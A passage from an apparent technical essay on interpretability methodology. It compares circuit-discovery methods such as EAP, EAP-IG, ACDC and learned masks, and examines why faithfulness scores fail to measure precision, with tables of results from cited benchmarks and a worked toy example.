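| EAP with learned ablation values | 0.77 | 0.30 |
| Learned mask | 0.74 | 0.03 |
| EAP with swaps between prompts | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| EAP-IG, interpolating inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| Node attribution patching, integrated gradients | 0.62 | 0.27 |
| Random | 0.44 | 0.75 |
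| Node attribution patching | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Exact activation patching of edges | 0.28 | 0.02 |

The CMD and AUC rankings are almost unrelated. Their rank correlation is −0.03 without the random baseline, and 0.35 if exact patching is also left out. Exact patching has the best CMD but the worst AUC, below even the random baseline. Because it is slow, Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples, which they think may explain some of its poor results.

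Among the three versions of EAP, swapping values between prompts gives a much better CMD than mean ablation does, but a slightly worse AUC. MIB's faithfulness test also swaps values between prompts, so it favours methods that search in the same way. The choice of ablation also affects the faithfulness of hand-found circuits.

These comparisons are only suggestive because the two columns come from different models. A method may work well on GPT-2 small but not on a tiny transformer trained on one task. Computing the CMD on the model with the known circuit would show whether the difference between models explains the results.

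Newer methods often lack even this check. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition in which three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits. The results give no AUC on the known circuit for any of the new entries, so the competition compared them on faithfulness alone. One entry, which averaged the scores of four existing methods, had the highest CPR for IOI in GPT-2 small (2.43), but we don't know whether it also found more of the right edges.

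When the whole true circuit is known, one can instead count errors directly. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) scores circuits on InterpBench by the number of edges that must be added or deleted to get the true circuit. The paper's own method predicts each component's activations from those of earlier components and keeps the few strongest links, without ablating anything. It recovers the known circuits about as accurately as EAP and EAP-IG, but Yin and colleagues note that, unlike learned masks, it is not designed for faithfulness.

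### What a smaller circuit says about the extra components

Faithfulness gives some information about false alarms. If a smaller circuit is as faithful as a larger one, the larger one contains components it doesn't need.

*MechRL* compares the sizes of circuits that reach a faithfulness of at least 0.9 in GPT-2 small, using a KL-divergence version of the score. For IOI, ACDC needs 211 edges and EAP-IG needs 1,000. For a simple logic puzzle about opposite statements, ACDC needs 155 and EAP-IG needs 2,000, so EAP-IG's circuit is about 13 times the size needed to reach that faithfulness.

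This puts an upper limit on precision if "circuit" means the smallest set that reproduces the behaviour. For IOI, that set has at most 211 edges, so the precision of EAP-IG's 1,000 edges is at most 0.21. In the running example, if 18 of the 30 recovered components are as faithful as all 30, precision in this sense is at most 0.60.

The limit doesn't apply if the circuit is defined as everything the behaviour depends on. The other 789 edges may include some that account for the last tenth of the faithfulness or push the model towards the wrong name. The comparison also doesn't identify which edges are unnecessary. Finding those requires removing edges one at a time or in groups, as minimality tests do.

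An edge is easy to identify as useless if it carries a head's output and the circuit includes none of that head's inputs. The head then receives only ablated information, so keeping the edge has the same effect as dropping it. Hanna and colleagues delete such edges before testing a circuit. For subject-verb agreement, this reduced a 1,000-edge EAP circuit to 807 edges and removed every edge from the 100-edge and 200-edge circuits. The deleted edges may still belong to the true circuit, because a method could find a head that matters but miss everything that feeds it.

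These comparisons require a test that keeps only the selected edges. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, keeping every outgoing edge of each selected component raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. A small circuit may therefore look as good as a large one because the test includes edges that the small circuit leaves out.

Faithfulness scores also require many prompts. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* points out that a poor circuit can match the model on a single prompt by coincidence, and that adding correct edges can then make the match worse.

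### Why a faithful circuit may contain the wrong components

Suppose a model has a logit difference of 3, which drops to 0 when everything is ablated. Its circuit consists of A and B, which each add 2, and C, which subtracts 1. Two other components, D and E, are outside the circuit. D does nothing, and E is a backup that adds 1 only when C is off.

| Recovered set | Logit difference | Faithfulness | Precision | Recall on the whole circuit |
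|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A, B, C, D | 3 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| A, B | 4 | 1.33 | 1 | 0.67 |
| A, E | 3 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 |

Three of the four sets have a faithfulness of 1, though their precision ranges from 0.50 to 1. D is a harmless false alarm. E helps the circuit only because the test has switched off C, and E plays no part in the intact model. The fourth set has no false alarms, but its faithfulness is not 1 because it omits C.

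Something similar seems to happen in models whose true circuit is fully known. Geng and colleagues ran EAP-IG on ten InterpBench models and kept circuits the same size as the known ones. In nine models, these circuits agreed with the full model's answers more often, on average, than the known circuit did. In the tenth, both agreed every time. A circuit of the same size that differs from the known one must include edges outside it, so in those nine models circuits with lower precision reproduced the behaviour better. The differences were small, since the known circuits agreed with the full model at least 97% of the time. The comparison is also a little unfair to the known circuits, because Geng and colleagues had to include every outgoing edge of each component in them. This increased the largest circuit from 30 edges to 587, and some of the added edges probably do nothing.

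Researchers sometimes also run the test in reverse, by ablating the circuit and checking that the behaviour fails. This can't detect false alarms either, because adding useless components to the circuit doesn't make the rest of the model perform any better. It is also a poor test of completeness, since removing only part of a circuit can easily ruin the behaviour, as Mueller and colleagues point out. *Query Circuits* (2025), which looks for circuits behind a model's answers to individual questions, ran this test on circuits from several methods. The circuits differed in faithfulness, but the rest of the model scored uniformly low whichever circuit was removed.

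### When the more faithful circuit is worse

Faithfulness might still help choose between two circuits, even if it can't measure precision. Geng and colleagues tested this with pairs of equal-sized circuits, so that neither had an advantage from keeping more of the model.

They measured faithfulness on 100 prompts by how closely each circuit's output probabilities matched the model's. On another 100 prompts, they ran each circuit, replaced the activations outside it with their values from other prompts, and counted how often it gave the same answer as the full model or, for Greater-Than, a valid answer. They call a pair of circuits misranked if the one with higher faithfulness does worse on this second measure, which doesn't assess overlap with a reference circuit.

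The table covers pairs of circuits found by the same method in four tasks: IOI, Greater-Than, docstring completion and acronyms. The loss is the average difference in behaviour between the two circuits in a misranked pair.

| Discovery method | Misranked, faithfulness with swaps | Loss | Misranked, faithfulness with zero ablation | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 1.8 points | 44.1% | 4.1 points |
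| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.1 points | 37.6% | 1.4 points |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.9 points | 39.9% | 1.4 points |
| Learned mask | 13.2% | 2.0 points | 42.9% | 11.8 points |

With swaps, the range of 13.2% to 24.4% overstates the problem, because most of the losses are small. The test has 100 prompts with three swaps each, so one percentage point is only three answers, and some of these misrankings probably come from chance in the choice of prompts. But Geng and colleagues also made circuits by replacing parts of the published ones, and 333 of the 2,879 misrankings among those involved losses of at least five points.

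A badly damaged circuit can even score higher on faithfulness than the known circuit. Geng and colleagues made 1,769 comparisons between the known circuits in the InterpBench models and edited versions of them. Under zero ablation, the edited circuit was more faithful but behaved worse in 539 comparisons, by at least five points in 364 of them. In one model, all 30 circuits with three quarters of their edges replaced scored higher on faithfulness than the known circuit. Their precision against the key was 0.25, and they gave the model's answer only 11% of the time, compared with 99.9% for the known circuit.

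Much of this comes from zero ablation, which also removes constants that these models get from components outside the circuit. With swaps, only 50 of the 1,769 comparisons went wrong, none by as much as five points. No circuit with half or more of its edges replaced was misranked against the known one. So faithfulness is quite good at rejecting mostly wrong circuits when the ablation suits the model.

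That is still not evidence that faithfulness detects false alarms. Each edit removed as many correct edges as it added wrong ones, so precision and recall fell together, and the circuits may have failed only because they lost correct edges. A test of precision alone would add wrong edges to the known circuit without removing any. The simple example above suggests that faithfulness would often not change.

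Geng and colleagues argue that misranking happens partly because ablation changes the inputs of the components that remain. A head in the circuit may rely on a signal from outside it, and if ablation replaces that signal, the head no longer behaves as it does in the intact model. To test this, they selected 100 misranked pairs and restored some of the intact model's signals on connections outside the circuits, without changing the circuits themselves. They tried up to 50 random choices of signals per pair and counted a success only if the same choice also corrected the ranking on new prompts.

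Restoring groups of connections reversed 96 of the 100 misrankings, and in 60 cases it was enough to restore about 5% of the eligible groups. This is good evidence that the ranking of two circuits can depend on a few signals from outside them, but weaker evidence that those signals caused the original mistake, because with 50 attempts, some change is quite likely to reverse a close ranking. The result would be more convincing if it were reported with how often the same search turns correct rankings into wrong ones.

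If the explanation is right, some of the important signals may come from components that belong in the circuit. This would be a recall problem, and removing false positives would not solve it.

### Reading recall and faithfulness together

Neither recall on planted parts nor faithfulness measures precision, but together they can narrow down what went wrong. Both must be measured at a fixed budget, and recall counts as high only if it is well above chance at that budget.

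Suppose the running example's circuit, with a recall of 0.8, also has a faithfulness of 0.95. High scores on both measures are the best result a partial key can give, but the circuit could still contain many false alarms, since selecting the entire model would score 1 on both. For gendered pronouns, the circuit in *MechRL* contained all seven known components and had a faithfulness of 0.997 with 628 edges, yet ACDC reached 0.94 with only 67 edges. The experimenters should therefore shrink the circuit until its faithfulness drops and note which components are removed first. If the planted parts stay while unlabelled ones are removed, many of the unlabelled ones were probably unnecessary. If the planted parts are removed and faithfulness stays high, the circuit may be using another route.

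If recall is 0.8 but faithfulness is only 0.1, the method has probably missed something in the host. Selecting exactly the ten planted parts would give perfect recall but probably a faithfulness close to 0, because nothing would bring those parts information about the prompt. Missing a single edge can be enough, which is how Hanna and colleagues explain EAP's unfaithful subject-verb circuit. Experimenters can restore the omitted components layer by layer to see where the behaviour returns. A faithfulness well above 1 also suggests that the circuit lacks components, in this case ones that normally suppress the answer.

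The opposite case, a circuit with perhaps three of the ten planted parts but a faithfulness of 0.95, is harder to interpret. The model may not use the planted parts, or the circuit may use a valid alternative, such as the other branch of an OR gate. The circuit may also work only because the rest of the model is switched off, like the set of A and E in the example above. Repeating the test with another type of ablation can show that a circuit depends on one setup. If the experimenters have already confirmed that the intact model needs the planted parts, they should give more weight to recall, because the circuit can produce the behaviour but does not fully explain how the model does so.

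When both scores are low, the method may have failed, or the budget may be too small. With EAP on subject-verb agreement, for example, the circuits were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 edges. Running other methods on the same planted model, with the same prompts, budget and ablation, helps to show which explanation is right. If the other methods score well on both, the method is at fault. If they all score badly, the experimenters should suspect their own setup and first check whether the model uses the planted parts on those prompts.
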